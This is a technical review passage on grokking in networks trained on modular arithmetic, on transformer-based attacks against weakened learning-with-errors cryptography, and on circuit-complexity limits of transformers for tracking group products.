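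The last column also casts doubt on the idea that memorizing requires large weights. At λ = 2 the network memorized with a squared norm of about 600, so most of the 14,686 at λ = 0.01 was unnecessary for memorizing. The excess probably came from the random starting weights, which weak decay had barely reduced. If so, the formula largely measures how long the starting weights take to shrink, and the norm ratio does not cleanly measure how much less efficient the memorizing circuit is.

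According to the formula, cutting the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make training 20 times as long if the norm ratio stays the same. But in the experiment, the mean time to generalize rose by a factor of 119, from 840 steps to about 100,000.

Weight decay alone shrinks the weights at a rate of ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so it shrinks their squared norm at about 2ηλ. Truong and colleagues instead give the rate for the squared norm as ηλ, or 0.001 per step in their experiment. They measured 0.0014 and attribute the difference to AdamW's adaptive steps. But 2ηλ is 0.002, so the squared norm shrank more slowly than it would under decay alone, as one would expect if the gradient keeps rebuilding some of the weights that decay removes.

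### Why the features keep changing

Shrinking the weights alone cannot make a memorizing network generalize. If every weight in a two-layer ReLU network without biases shrinks by the same factor, all the scores shrink in proportion and every prediction stays the same. The weights have to change direction, which requires the training loss to still produce a gradient after the network has fitted its training set.

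Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trace this gradient to an error that weight decay itself leaves behind. They study networks trained with squared error and describe them by their kernel, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The kernel has a strength Λ along each direction in the space of possible outputs, such as a wave in x + y. With weight decay, a two-layer ReLU network whose kernel stays fixed never reaches its targets exactly. Along a direction of strength Λ, the share of the target that it fails to produce is

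$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

where λ is the weight decay divided by a constant from the loss. A direction with Λ = 18λ is missing 10 percent of its target, and one with Λ = 2λ is missing half. The network can still classify every training pair correctly, because the correct answer only needs the highest score.

The missing part continues to drive training. For a single wave, Pracher and colleagues derive

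$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right),$$

where y is the size of the wave in the target and a measures how strongly the remaining error increases Λ. The first term makes the kernel stronger along the wave, and the second is the shrinkage from weight decay. Λ rises smoothly toward the level at which they balance. Test accuracy can nevertheless rise suddenly, if many withheld pairs switch to the correct answer at about the same value of Λ.

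Because of the factor λ in front, the time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ) when decay is weak. According to the equation, training can also fail in three ways. If ηλ is too small, training ends before Λ is large enough. If λ is too large, the balance point lies below the level needed for generalization. At still larger λ, the network cannot fit even the training set. Separately, too high a learning rate makes the training steps unstable.

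Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 one-block transformers on addition modulo 23 over a grid of learning rates (η) and weight decays (λ). As expected, the transformers memorized when both settings were small, grokked in a band of intermediate values, and failed when weight decay was strong or the learning rate was high. A curve of the form η = constant/λ fitted the border between memorization and grokking well. Among the transformers that grokked, the time to reach 80 percent test accuracy was proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 7,560 two-layer networks had the same layout.

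The match is weaker evidence for the theory than one might expect from the number of runs. Pracher and colleagues fitted the curves for the two-layer networks to the observed borders, without measuring Λ independently. They also assume that a is positive and nearly constant. They point out that ridge regression, whose features never change, can grok with the same 1/(ηλ) timing, so this timing is not enough to establish that a network is learning features. More direct evidence comes from a two-layer network trained modulo 97. Its kernel became increasingly wave-like between steps 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time.

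*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports a similar process under cross-entropy. It uses an unusual training method in which every step has a fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the loss barely changes. In 20 runs trained on 80 percent of the table modulo 31, training loss varied by less than 8 percent between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on withheld pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent. The share of hidden activity that depended only on x + y rose from about 2 to 12 percent.

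The loss in this period was about 1.5, which means the network gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 22 percent, compared with 3 percent for guessing. So the network could generalize without first becoming confident. Its hidden layer also learned sooner than its output layer. A new output layer, fitted only to the training pairs, reached 90 percent on withheld pairs at step 6,500, at least 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did. The special steps matter, however, because in deeper networks trained with ordinary normalized gradients, the loss kept falling while test accuracy rose.

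### Can a network grok without weight decay?

Gromov's network generalized under plain gradient descent with no regularization, and the OpenAI group's most extreme example also used no weight decay. Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, got the opposite result in October after training 30 one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113, for 50,000 steps each. All 15 runs with a weight decay of 1 generalized, after between 11,400 and 21,900 steps. None of the 15 runs without weight decay did. They ended at about 26 percent test accuracy, close to what a network could get by memorizing the training pairs and ignoring the order of the inputs, since 30 percent of withheld pairs appear in the training set in reverse order.

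Training length is one of at least three differences between these experiments that could explain the conflict. In the OpenAI experiment, test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000, so a researcher who stopped at 50,000 would have recorded a failure to generalize. Itin's runs show that weight decay was needed to generalize within 50,000 steps, but not whether networks without it would have generalized later.

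Gromov and the OpenAI group also trained on more data, about half of the table, while Itin used 30 percent. Weight decay seems to matter more when the amount of data is closer to the threshold, as it did for Tian's networks modulo 71.

Data can also change the delay by more than the norm formula allows. With half of the table modulo 113, Truong and colleagues' transformers generalized after about 1,600 steps. Itin's had nearly the same design, learning rate and weight decay, but took at least seven times as long with 30 percent. For the formula to give a delay of 10,000 steps at these settings, the squared norm would have to shrink by a factor of almost 500 million. (Itin also processed the whole training set at every step instead of in batches, which may account for some of the difference.)

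Gromov's loss was squared error, which gives every score a fixed target. Cross-entropy sets no such target, so once every training pair is correct, a network can always lower the loss by scaling up all its scores. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that this growth delays generalization and, because of rounding, eventually stops learning altogether.

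The problem arises in the softmax function. Suppose the correct answer modulo 113 has a score 22 higher than each of the other 112. After dividing by the largest term, softmax adds 1 and 112 copies of $e^{-22}$ to get about 1.00000003. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent a value so close to 1, so the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1. The correct answer then has a probability of 1 and a loss of 0, and the part of the gradient that would raise its score vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

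They tested the idea by removing the cause in two ways. One replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. The other removed the part of each training step that points along the current weights, which mostly rescales the scores. Networks then grokked without weight decay or other regularization. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small enough that the gradient doesn't vanish, whatever its effect on the competition between circuits.

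Itin did not try either remedy, so rounding remains a possible reason for the 15 failures. Itin also tested whether grokking is caused by the sudden spikes in training loss that are common with adaptive optimizers. Two methods of damping the updates cut the typical largest spike after memorization to about a quarter of its size, without significantly delaying generalization. The runs without weight decay had some much larger spikes and still failed. Itin ran each damping method with only three random seeds, so the test could have missed a small effect.

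The successful runs without weight decay show that it is not strictly necessary. They also conflict with Pracher and colleagues' equation, in which growth stops completely at λ = 0. Gromov's network used the same kind of loss and still developed waves without weight decay, so some other source of remaining error must have kept its features changing. For a transformer trained with cross-entropy on a small part of the table, however, leaving out weight decay usually delays generalization for a very long time or prevents it.

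### Larger starting weights

A larger initialization lengthens the delay for two reasons. The simpler one is that weight decay has more to remove. Multiplying all the starting weights by α multiplies the squared norm by α², which adds

$$\frac{\ln \alpha^2}{2\eta\lambda} = \frac{\ln\alpha}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps to the time needed to reach a given norm. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, doubling the starting weights adds about 700 steps, and making them ten times larger adds about 2,300. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* cites a proof by Lyu, Jin and colleagues that has the same form. In the networks they study, the change from a kernel solution to a maximum-margin one takes a time of order (ln α)/λ when α is large and λ is small.

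The size of the starting weights also affects what the network learns first. When the weights are large, small changes to them change the outputs a lot, so the network can fit the training set while still in the kernel regime, where it needs a constant share of the table to generalize. A network with small starting weights has to change its features to fit the training set, so some of the useful structure forms during memorization. Liu and colleagues' *Omnigrok* produced delays in generalization by using large starting weights, and removed them by restricting the weight norm.

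The delay depends on more than the size of the starting weights. In Pracher and colleagues' equation, the delay is shorter when the kernel starts with some strength along the waves in x + y, because it has less far to grow.

### Wrong answers in the training set

In *To grok or not to grok* (2023), Doshi and colleagues replaced some of the training answers with wrong ones. A network can only memorize these corrupted labels, so they offer a direct way to see what weight decay removes.

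Doshi and colleagues found that, without regularization, a network could memorize all the wrong answers in its training data and still get every withheld pair right. Separate neurons handled memorization and generalization. The generalizing neurons' weights had most of their strength in one frequency, while the memorizing neurons' weights were spread over many, so the researchers could tell them apart. Removing the memorizing neurons lowered accuracy on the corrupted examples and improved it on the correct ones.

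With enough weight decay, training had two stages. The network first grokked, reaching high accuracy on both training and test data, and reproduced even the wrong training labels. Later it stopped reproducing the wrong ones. When 30 percent of the training labels were corrupted, for example, training accuracy fell suddenly from 100 to 70 percent, because the network now gave the true sum for the corrupted pairs too.

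The efficiency argument explains this well. The general circuit fits all the correctly labeled examples with a fixed weight penalty, while each mislabeled example needs extra weights of its own. If weight decay is strong enough, the penalty on those extra weights exceeds the loss from not fitting the example.

Other kinds of regularization produced the same result in different ways. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, pushed all the neurons toward waves, as weight decay did. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activity, left the memorizing neurons in place but reduced their output and increased the output of the generalizing neurons.

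### Larger and deeper networks

A few neurons are enough to add modulo p exactly, so nearly every network in these experiments is more than large enough to represent the rule. Size matters more for memorization. Storing the answers to 30 percent of the addition table modulo 113 takes about 26,000 bits. A network too small to store them cannot memorize first and generalize later, and it can fit the training set only by using some regularity in the data.

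A network with enough capacity for both the memorizing and the generalizing solution will show a delay only if it memorizes faster than it generalizes. Song and Ye (2026) treat these two times as functions of the number of parameters and look for the size at which they are equal. On one side of that size, the network memorizes first and can grok, while on the other it learns the rule as soon as it fits the training set, so there is no delay. They also report datasets on which models of any size fail to grok reliably, so choosing the right size cannot compensate for unsuitable data.

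In Truong and colleagues' runs, the memorization and generalization times approached each other for a different reason. Their transformer stayed nearly the same size while the modulus rose from 53 to 127, which increased the training set from about 1,400 pairs to about 8,100. Memorization time rose from 250 steps to 1,086 and generalization time fell from 2,336 steps to 1,671, so the ratio between them dropped from about 9 to 1.5. With a still larger table, the delay might disappear without any change in how the network learns addition.

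Widening a network also brings it closer to the kernel regime under standard scaling. The network can therefore memorize easily but still be slow to develop waves, unless the experimenter adjusts the starting weights and learning rate too.

Depth also interacts with the other settings. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* reports 40 runs each for networks of width 256 with three, four and five hidden layers. All 120 runs reached perfect accuracy on withheld pairs modulo 31. For these depths, the learning rate of the last layer was tuned separately in every run. Most of the runs also passed a stricter test, which required the features to improve and test accuracy to rise near the peak of the training loss, while every training pair remained correct. No run passed that test when the width was doubled with the same recipe.

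The same study found a clearer problem with depth in transformers. With one block, all ten runs modulo 113 generalized and kept every training pair correct. With two blocks, the networks reached 99 percent accuracy on withheld pairs, but 1,400 to 5,700 steps later they began to get training pairs wrong. Test accuracy fell and fluctuated, ending below 99 percent in six of the ten runs.

Comparisons between architectures have the same difficulty, since a setting that works for one may fail for another. Pracher and colleagues' grids help because they cover a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. Two-layer networks and transformers had the same arrangement of memorization, grokking and failure, so attention does not seem to cause the overall pattern. The optimizer can matter more than the architecture. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, Truong and colleagues' transformer generalized in all five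 runs with AdamW. With plain stochastic gradient descent at the same settings, it never memorized the training data, because weight decay shrank its weights almost to zero before it could learn.

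## Can transformers learn modular arithmetic at the scale used in cryptography?

Transformers can learn to add up to 128 numbers modulo q, for q close to a million, but only approximately and only with carefully chosen training examples. Researchers study this mainly because several new encryption systems rely on modular sums with a hidden rule. They have used transformers to break weakened versions of these systems, but the parameters of those versions are still far from the ones real systems use.

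### Too many inputs to cover

In the two-term tables, a network trains on a sizeable share of all possible inputs, which is impossible with many terms. There are about $3.6 \times 10^{38}$ ways to choose 16 numbers modulo 257, so ten million examples cover roughly 3 in every $10^{32}$ of them. The example most similar to a typical test input matches it in only about four of the 16 positions. Changing any one of the other 12 can change the answer to any number from 0 to 256, so memorized examples don't help predict new ones.

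Two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of terms exactly. The difficulty is finding such a solution by gradient descent.

### Gradients that carry little information

*Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple case in which a network receives x and must predict ax mod p, where a is fixed but unknown. As x runs from 0 to p − 1, the target rises and drops back about a times, so for most values of a it is a high-frequency sawtooth.

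Gradient descent can learn about a only through the gradient. Let f be the network's output, $h_a$ the target (shifted and rescaled to have mean zero) and E the average over all x. For squared error, the gradient with respect to a weight w is

$$2\,E\!\left[(f - h_a)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right].$$

Only the part $E[h_a\, \partial f/\partial w]$ depends on a. It measures how strongly one fixed function, ∂f/∂w, correlates with the target. If the p − 1 possible targets were uncorrelated, no single function could correlate strongly with many of them, and its average squared correlation would be at most 1/(p − 1) of its squared size. Some targets are correlated. For example, the outputs for a and p − a are exact opposites when x is not 0, because they always add up to p. But most pairs are nearly uncorrelated, and Takhanov and colleagues prove that the gradient's variance over the choice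 of a is at most of order $1/\sqrt{p}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the gradient is almost the same for every a when p is large.

The theorem does not by itself rule out training at the sizes discussed here. It implies that distinguishing the values of a takes more than about $p^{1/6}$ steps, which is only 10 for p near a million. A single pair (x, ax) is also enough to find a by division. Finally, the theorem concerns a hidden multiplier, which plain addition does not have.

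Their experiment is not decisive either. They trained a small network to predict the fractional part of ax from 1,000 values of x between −100 and 100, and its error never fell below that of always answering ½. But for any a above 5, the function repeats more than 1,000 times over that range, so the network had less than one training point per period on average.

Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modular Multiplication*, fitted the multiplier directly, without a neural network, using a loss that compares angles on a circle. The loss has a deep minimum at the correct value and only small fluctuations elsewhere. For p = 222,553, the search succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, taking between 2,952 and 172,156 steps. This was not consistently much better than trying every value in turn.

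### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of recovering a secret vector s from noisy modular sums. Each sample consists of a random vector a of n numbers modulo q and the value

$$b = a_1 s_1 + \dots + a_n s_n + e \bmod q,$$

where e is a small random error. Take q = 11, a = (3, 7, 2), the secret (1, 0, 1) and an error of 1. The secret selects the first and third numbers, so b = 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. An eavesdropper sees only (3, 7, 2) and 6.

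If errors are at most 1 in either direction, this sample leaves two of the eight possible binary secrets, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). A second sample, (6, 1, 9) with b = 5, rules out (0, 1, 0), which would need an error of 4. Trying every secret is easy with three entries, but takes about $10^{22}$ attempts with 256 entries, of which 14 are 1.

The problem is hard only because it has both errors and a modulus. Without errors, linear algebra finds the secret from about n samples when q is prime, and linear regression can find it despite the errors if there is no modulus. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the full problem at suitable parameters, even on a quantum computer, which is why several post-quantum cryptography standards rely on it.

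### From a trained model to the secret

*SALSA* (Wenger, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first attack on LWE that uses a transformer. The attack trains the transformer to predict b from a, using samples that share one secret. A model that predicts better than chance must have learned something about the secret, which the attack can extract in two ways.

The direct method gives the model a vector that is zero except for one large number in position i. The correct output is close to 0 if the secret has a 0 in that position, and large if it has a 1.

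The other method takes a real sample and changes one number in it. In the example above, changing the 7 in (3, 7, 2) doesn't affect the correct output, because the secret doesn't include that position, but changing the 3 to 8 raises the output by 5. Repeating this for many samples and every position gives a guess at the whole secret. The model can be quite inaccurate. Wenger and colleagues use this method once 30 percent of predictions fall within a tenth of q of the right answer, compared with 20 percent for random guesses.

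An attacker can check a guess at the secret without knowing the true one. If the guess is correct, subtracting the predicted sums from the observed values leaves only the small errors. With q = 251, these errors are typically about 3, while a wrong guess leaves differences with a standard deviation of about 72.5.

SALSA recovered binary secrets with up to 128 entries, of which at most three or four were 1. There are only about 10.7 million ways to place four 1s among 128 positions, so a computer could have tried them all. SALSA also needed millions of samples with the same secret, far more than an eavesdropper could expect to collect.

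In the experiments without errors, these transformers learned little modular arithmetic. With one multiplier, they succeeded for q up to 22 bits long, but needed between 10q and 50q examples, enough to memorize every input. With two multipliers, they reached 90 percent accuracy only for q below 1,000, and with three or more they failed at every setting tried. Binary secrets were easier, but Wenger and colleagues did not reach high accuracy for secrets with more than eight entries.

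### Making the numbers smaller

Later attacks improved mainly by transforming the samples before training. Adding two samples gives another sample with the same secret. The two samples in the example are (3, −4, 2) and (−5, 1, −2) when their remainders are written as close to zero as possible. Their sum, (−2, −3, 0), has smaller entries, but the error has doubled to 2. Lattice reduction algorithms search for combinations with small entries.

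*SALSA PICANTE* (Li, 2023) introduced this step. It needs only 4n original samples, because different subsets of them yield millions of reduced ones. According to *NoMod* (2025), a later study of attacks on a variant of LWE, PICANTE also recovers parts of the secret from the transformer's attention weights. *SALSA VERDE* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2023) improved the reduction and extended the attack to ternary secrets, whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, and to other small secrets. *SALSA FRESCA* (Stevens, Wenger and colleagues, 2024) cut the time for reducing one matrix of samples at n = 512 from about 350 hours on one processor to 13. It also represented each number as a point on a circle, so the transformer no longer had to learn that q − 1 and 0 are neighbours.

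| Attack | Dimension n | Length of q | Secret types attacked | Most nonzero entries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICANTE | 256 | 23 bits | binary | 31 |
| PICANTE | 350 | 32 bits | binary | 60 |
| VERDE | 256 | 12 bits | binary, ternary | 8 binary, 9 ternary |
| VERDE | 512 | 41 bits | binary, ternary | 63 binary, 66 ternary |
| FRESCA | 768 | 35 bits | binary, ternary | 9 |
| FRESCA | 1,024 | 50 bits | binary, ternary | 13 |

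A larger q makes the attack easier, because lattice reduction can then shrink the entries further relative to q. If the entries are small enough, the sum for a sparse secret usually stays between −q/2 and q/2, so it doesn't wrap around and the problem is close to ordinary linear regression. Li and colleagues found that the attack usually recovers a secret when a large share of its sums don't wrap around. The attacks seem to succeed largely because these sums don't require modular arithmetic, and Lauter and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on whether the transformers learned it at all.

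### Sparser training inputs

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add N known numbers modulo q. With uniformly random training inputs and 16 terms modulo 257, only 1.3 percent of the transformer's answers were off by no more than 0.5 percent of q, which here means by at most 1. Random guessing would do about as well. Two changes to training raised the figure to 99.8 percent.

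The first change sets many positions in the training inputs to zero. With 16 terms, about 15 percent of the training inputs have random numbers in every position, and nearly 4 percent have a random number in only one. During training, accuracy rises first on inputs with few nonzero terms and later on those with more. The test inputs remain uniformly random.

The second change is to the loss. The transformer outputs a point in the plane, and its direction from the center gives the answer. Early in training, the output is nearly the same for every input. The best constant output under squared error is the center itself, the average of all points on the circle, and it has no direction. Saxena and colleagues therefore add a penalty,

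$$\alpha\left(r^2 + \frac{1}{r^2}\right),$$

where r is the distance from the center. It is smallest at r = 1 and grows without limit as r approaches 0.

The sparse inputs account for the improvement at 16 terms. Accuracy reached 99.9 percent with sparse inputs and plain squared error, but stayed at 1.2 percent with the new penalty and no sparse inputs. The penalty mattered more in the experiments with hidden secrets.

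The method worked for up to 128 terms and for q up to 974,269, with 93.3 percent of answers within the tolerance at the largest setting. At that modulus, an answer counts as correct if it is within 4,871 of the true value in either direction, so this is a good approximation and not exact addition. The method also reached about 95 percent exact accuracy on $(a_1 + \dots + a_{16})^2 + a_1$ modulo 257, a rule outside the form that Doshi and colleagues conjectured two-layer networks can learn. Products of 16 numbers were harder, and the transformer learned them modulo 97 and 257 but stayed near chance modulo 3,329.

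Filling the positions with a fixed number other than zero, such as 160 when the modulus is 257, worked about as well. Sums with many copies of 160 still wrap around often, so the number of terms that vary may matter more than how often the sums wrap.

Saxena and colleagues also recovered binary secrets with six nonzero entries out of 64, which they describe as doubling the reach of earlier attacks. But they left out LWE's errors, and without those, linear algebra solves the problem immediately. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what transformers can learn than about the security of LWE.

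### Training with a second modulus

Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, object that sparse training teaches a network on a different mix of inputs from the one it will face. Most of the test inputs have no zeros when q is much larger than N. They prove that if the average error on inputs without zeros is at least ε, and the training error is at most δ, the gap between test and training error is at least

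$$\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{1}{q}\right)^{N} - \delta.$$

The formula assumes the error ε and does not show that sparse training causes it. With 16 terms modulo 257, about 14 percent of the sparse method's training inputs have no zeros, so the average error on such inputs is at most about seven times the error over the whole training mix. A network that does very well on fresh examples of that mix must therefore also do well on the test. Kikuchi and colleagues say they do not mean the argument as a criticism of the earlier work, since some way of making the task easier is necessary.

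Their experiments give a stronger reason to look for alternatives. With eight terms modulo 97, removing the bias terms from the transformer lowered the sparse method's accuracy from 74.9% to 1.2%. They have no direct evidence that the change in inputs causes this fragility.

Their own method keeps the inputs uniform, but for a random share of the examples, usually between 10 and 40 percent, the transformer must give the sum modulo Kq instead of q, with K between 4 and 9. Take q = 11, K = 4 and the terms 9, 8, 7 and 10, which add up to 34. Modulo 11, the sum wraps three times and leaves 1. Modulo 44, it does not wrap, and the answer is 34. The easier answer, modulo 44, determines the answer modulo 11, so what the network learns for one question can help with the other.

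With 16 terms modulo 257 and 100,000 training examples, the new method got 93.0 percent of answers exactly right, compared with 11.8 percent for sparse training. For 128 terms modulo 974,269, the results depended heavily on the amount of data:

| Distinct examples | Auxiliary modulus | Sparse inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 97.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 100.0% | 93.9% |

These figures count an answer as correct if its error is at most 5 percent of q, ten times the tolerance that Saxena and colleagues used. They show that the new method needs far less data, but sparse training also works when data are plentiful.

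Neither method can be used directly in an attack. The experimenter must know the full sum before reduction to compute the answer modulo Kq, but an eavesdropper on LWE sees only its remainder modulo q. The eavesdropper also can't choose samples with many zeros.

### Repeated examples

An eavesdropper can, however, train on the same samples many times. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, found that this can help even when new examples are free. They trained transformers to multiply two integers between 1 and a million and give the result modulo 67. Every model processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct ones varied:

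| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Models above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The models overfitted when they had too few distinct examples and learned nothing when they had too many. Longer training helped somewhat. After two billion training examples, five of the 19 models trained on 100 million distinct examples had learned the task, but none of the models that received a new example every time had learned it.

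Repeating only part of the data also worked. Accuracy reached 92 percent when 25 million randomly chosen examples appeared 18 times each, mixed with 150 million that appeared once. Choosing the repeated examples deliberately was no better than choosing them at random, so the effect does not come from easier examples. Its cause is still unclear. Unlike grokking, the effect involved no long delay.

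In April 2026, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues applied data repetition to noisy LWE in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*. Lattice reduction shrinks the later entries of each vector but leaves the first ones nearly as large as before. Earlier transformer attacks failed when a secret had more than three nonzero entries in these unreduced positions, but the new attack recovered secrets with up to eight.

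The experiments with n = 256 and a 20-bit modulus tested four secrets with four such entries each. With 200 million distinct examples, training on each example once recovered none of the secrets, and training on each ten times recovered three. The experiments then used stepwise regression, which adds or removes one variable at a time, to find the rest of the secret.

The best result for binary secrets in this setting rose from 33 nonzero entries to 70. With n = 512 and a 41-bit modulus, it rose from 63 to 75. With n = 512 and a 28-bit modulus, the new attack reached 12 nonzero entries, the same as an earlier attack that didn't use a neural network.

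Some of the largest training sets were synthetic. Alfarano and colleagues generated random vectors with the same spread as reduced ones. This took about 1,000 processor hours, compared with about 42 million for all their properly reduced data. They report equal recovery rates with both kinds, but a real attacker would still have to reduce the samples.

### The distance from real encryption

The computation this reduction requires keeps many researchers from working on the problem, so *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) provides five sets of reduced samples. It also reports how well two existing attacks perform on them. One is SALSA with FRESCA's improvements. The other, Cool & Cruel, uses no neural network. It tries all likely values for the secret's unreduced positions and finds the others by linear regression.

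| n | Length of q | Unreduced positions | SALSA, most nonzero entries | Cool & Cruel, most nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20 bits | 37 | 33 | 22 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 69 | 63 | 60 |
| 512 | 28 bits | 225 | 9 | 12 |
| 512 | 12 bits | 411 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 26 bits | 750 | 5 | 6 |

These results are for binary secrets. Both attacks do well only where lattice reduction has already shrunk most positions, and the transformer has no clear advantage elsewhere. The n = 256 set alone took 40 million processor hours.

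*TAPAS* also cites a 2025 benchmark by several of the same researchers, in which machine-learning attacks matched or beat classical lattice attacks on some problems with realistic n and q but sparse secrets. The machine-learning attacks also use classical lattice reduction, so these results don't reflect machine learning alone. The benchmark also provides little evidence about secrets that are not sparse.

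The attacks differ most from standardized encryption in how many nonzero entries the secrets have. CRYSTALS-Kyber, a standardized system, uses q = 3,329, which is 12 bits long, and *TAPAS* gives its secret entries as whole numbers from −3 to 3. With that distribution, about 69 percent of the entries, or roughly 350 out of 512, are nonzero. At n = 512 and 12 bits, the attacks in the table recovered secrets with six nonzero entries. There are about 24 trillion ways to place six 1s among 512 positions, few enough for a supercomputer to try them all. Kyber also uses a variant of LWE with additional structure, which *TAPAS* does not cover.

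Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is a closer target because some proposals use sparse secrets for speed. At n = 1,024, these secrets have as few as 64 nonzero entries, with q smaller than 50 bits. FRESCA recovered secrets with only 13 nonzero entries, and its larger 50-bit q made the problem easier.

*Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, 2024) examines whether gradient-based attacks face a permanent disadvantage. It puts attackers that process samples directly and attackers that learn by gradients into one mathematical framework, and *TAPAS* cites it as an argument that machine-learning attacks are not inherently limited. Even without an inherent limit, ordinary training might not find a successful attack.

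## Which architectures can compute a running product in a finite group?

A single-layer recurrent network can compute a running product in any finite group, for sequences of any length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers probably cannot do this for groups such as $A_5$ and $S_5$, and neither can the most common state-space models, although their design resembles that of a recurrent network. The argument for these limits depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

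### The word problem

In the word problem for a group, a network reads a sequence of elements $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_k$ and outputs their product, usually after every element. For $\mathbb{Z}_2$, this means tracking parity, which is whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. For $S_5$, it means tracking the positions of five objects as they are repeatedly rearranged.

Word problems are the standard test of state tracking, keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes with each input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that some familiar tasks, such as following a chess game or a story in which five people trade coins, contain the word problem for $S_5$. The paper gives a series of 12 chess moves that swaps two black pieces and leaves everything else in place, so a model that can track the position after every move can also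 multiply permutations. The proof requires a notation that lists only the start and end square of each move. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

### Why the group matters

Theorists classify such problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps it takes when gates work in parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1, so they can count in very few steps. NC¹, which contains all of TC⁰, allows each gate at most two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length. If the number of bits in a transformer's arithmetic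 grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰.

By Barrington's theorem, from the 1980s, the word problem for $S_5$ is as hard as any problem in NC¹. The proof represents logical operations as products of permutations. Let a be the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1 and b the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. Then $a\,b\,a^{-1}b^{-1}$ is the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. Suppose a and $a^{-1}$ are included only if one condition holds, and b and $b^{-1}$ only if another does. The product is then this third cycle if both conditions hold. Otherwise the remaining factors cancel and it is the identity, so the product computes "and". Multiplying by the inverse of the third cycle gives "not".

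The result is also a cycle of all five objects, so it can replace a or b in a larger product of the same form. Nesting these products d levels deep takes $4^d$ elements. A circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ therefore becomes a sequence of about $n^2$ permutations, and anything that solves the word problem can evaluate the circuit.

In a commutative group, $a\,b\,a^{-1}b^{-1}$ is always the identity, so the construction fails at the first level. In $S_3$ it fails at the second level, because products of this form are always even permutations, and the even permutations of three objects commute. In $S_4$ it fails at the third level. Groups in which it fails at some level are called solvable. Barrington's theorem covers all the others, the smallest of which is $A_5$.

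For solvable groups, a few rounds of counting are enough. Every element of $S_3$ is a rotation of a triangle by m thirds of a turn, followed by e flips, where e is 0 or 1. The product of k such elements has

$$\text{flips} = \sum_{i} e_i \bmod 2, \qquad \text{rotation} = \sum_{i} (-1)^{e_1 + \dots + e_{i-1}}\, m_i \bmod 3.$$

A circuit can first count the flips before each position to determine whether the next rotation goes forwards or backwards, and then add up the rotations. Both steps have constant depth, however long the sequence. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends this classification to systems with irreversible operations, such as overwriting a value. Only its largest class contains $S_5$.

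A constant-depth circuit for $S_5$ would therefore prove that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. Most theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has even proved unconditionally that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

### Multiplying pairs in parallel

A group operation is associative, so a network can compute running products in parallel rounds instead of multiplying one element at a time. In the first round, it combines each element with the one before it, so each position holds the product of the last two elements. After a second round, each position holds the product of the last four, and after seven rounds, the last 128. Seven rounds are therefore enough to compute every running product of a 100-element sequence.

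*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can track the state of any system with finitely many states, which includes computing a running product in a finite group. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the width does not depend on the length. For solvable groups, the paper proves that a constant number of layers is enough. Some layers must then become wider as sequences get longer, though, because the network has to represent the remainder of every total that may occur. Periodic activations such as the sine remove this requirement.

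For non-solvable groups, a transformer with a constant number of layers and polynomial width cannot compute the product at every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. A single transformer could still work at every length anyone will use, because doubling the length adds only one round of pairwise multiplication, and 30 rounds cover about a billion elements.

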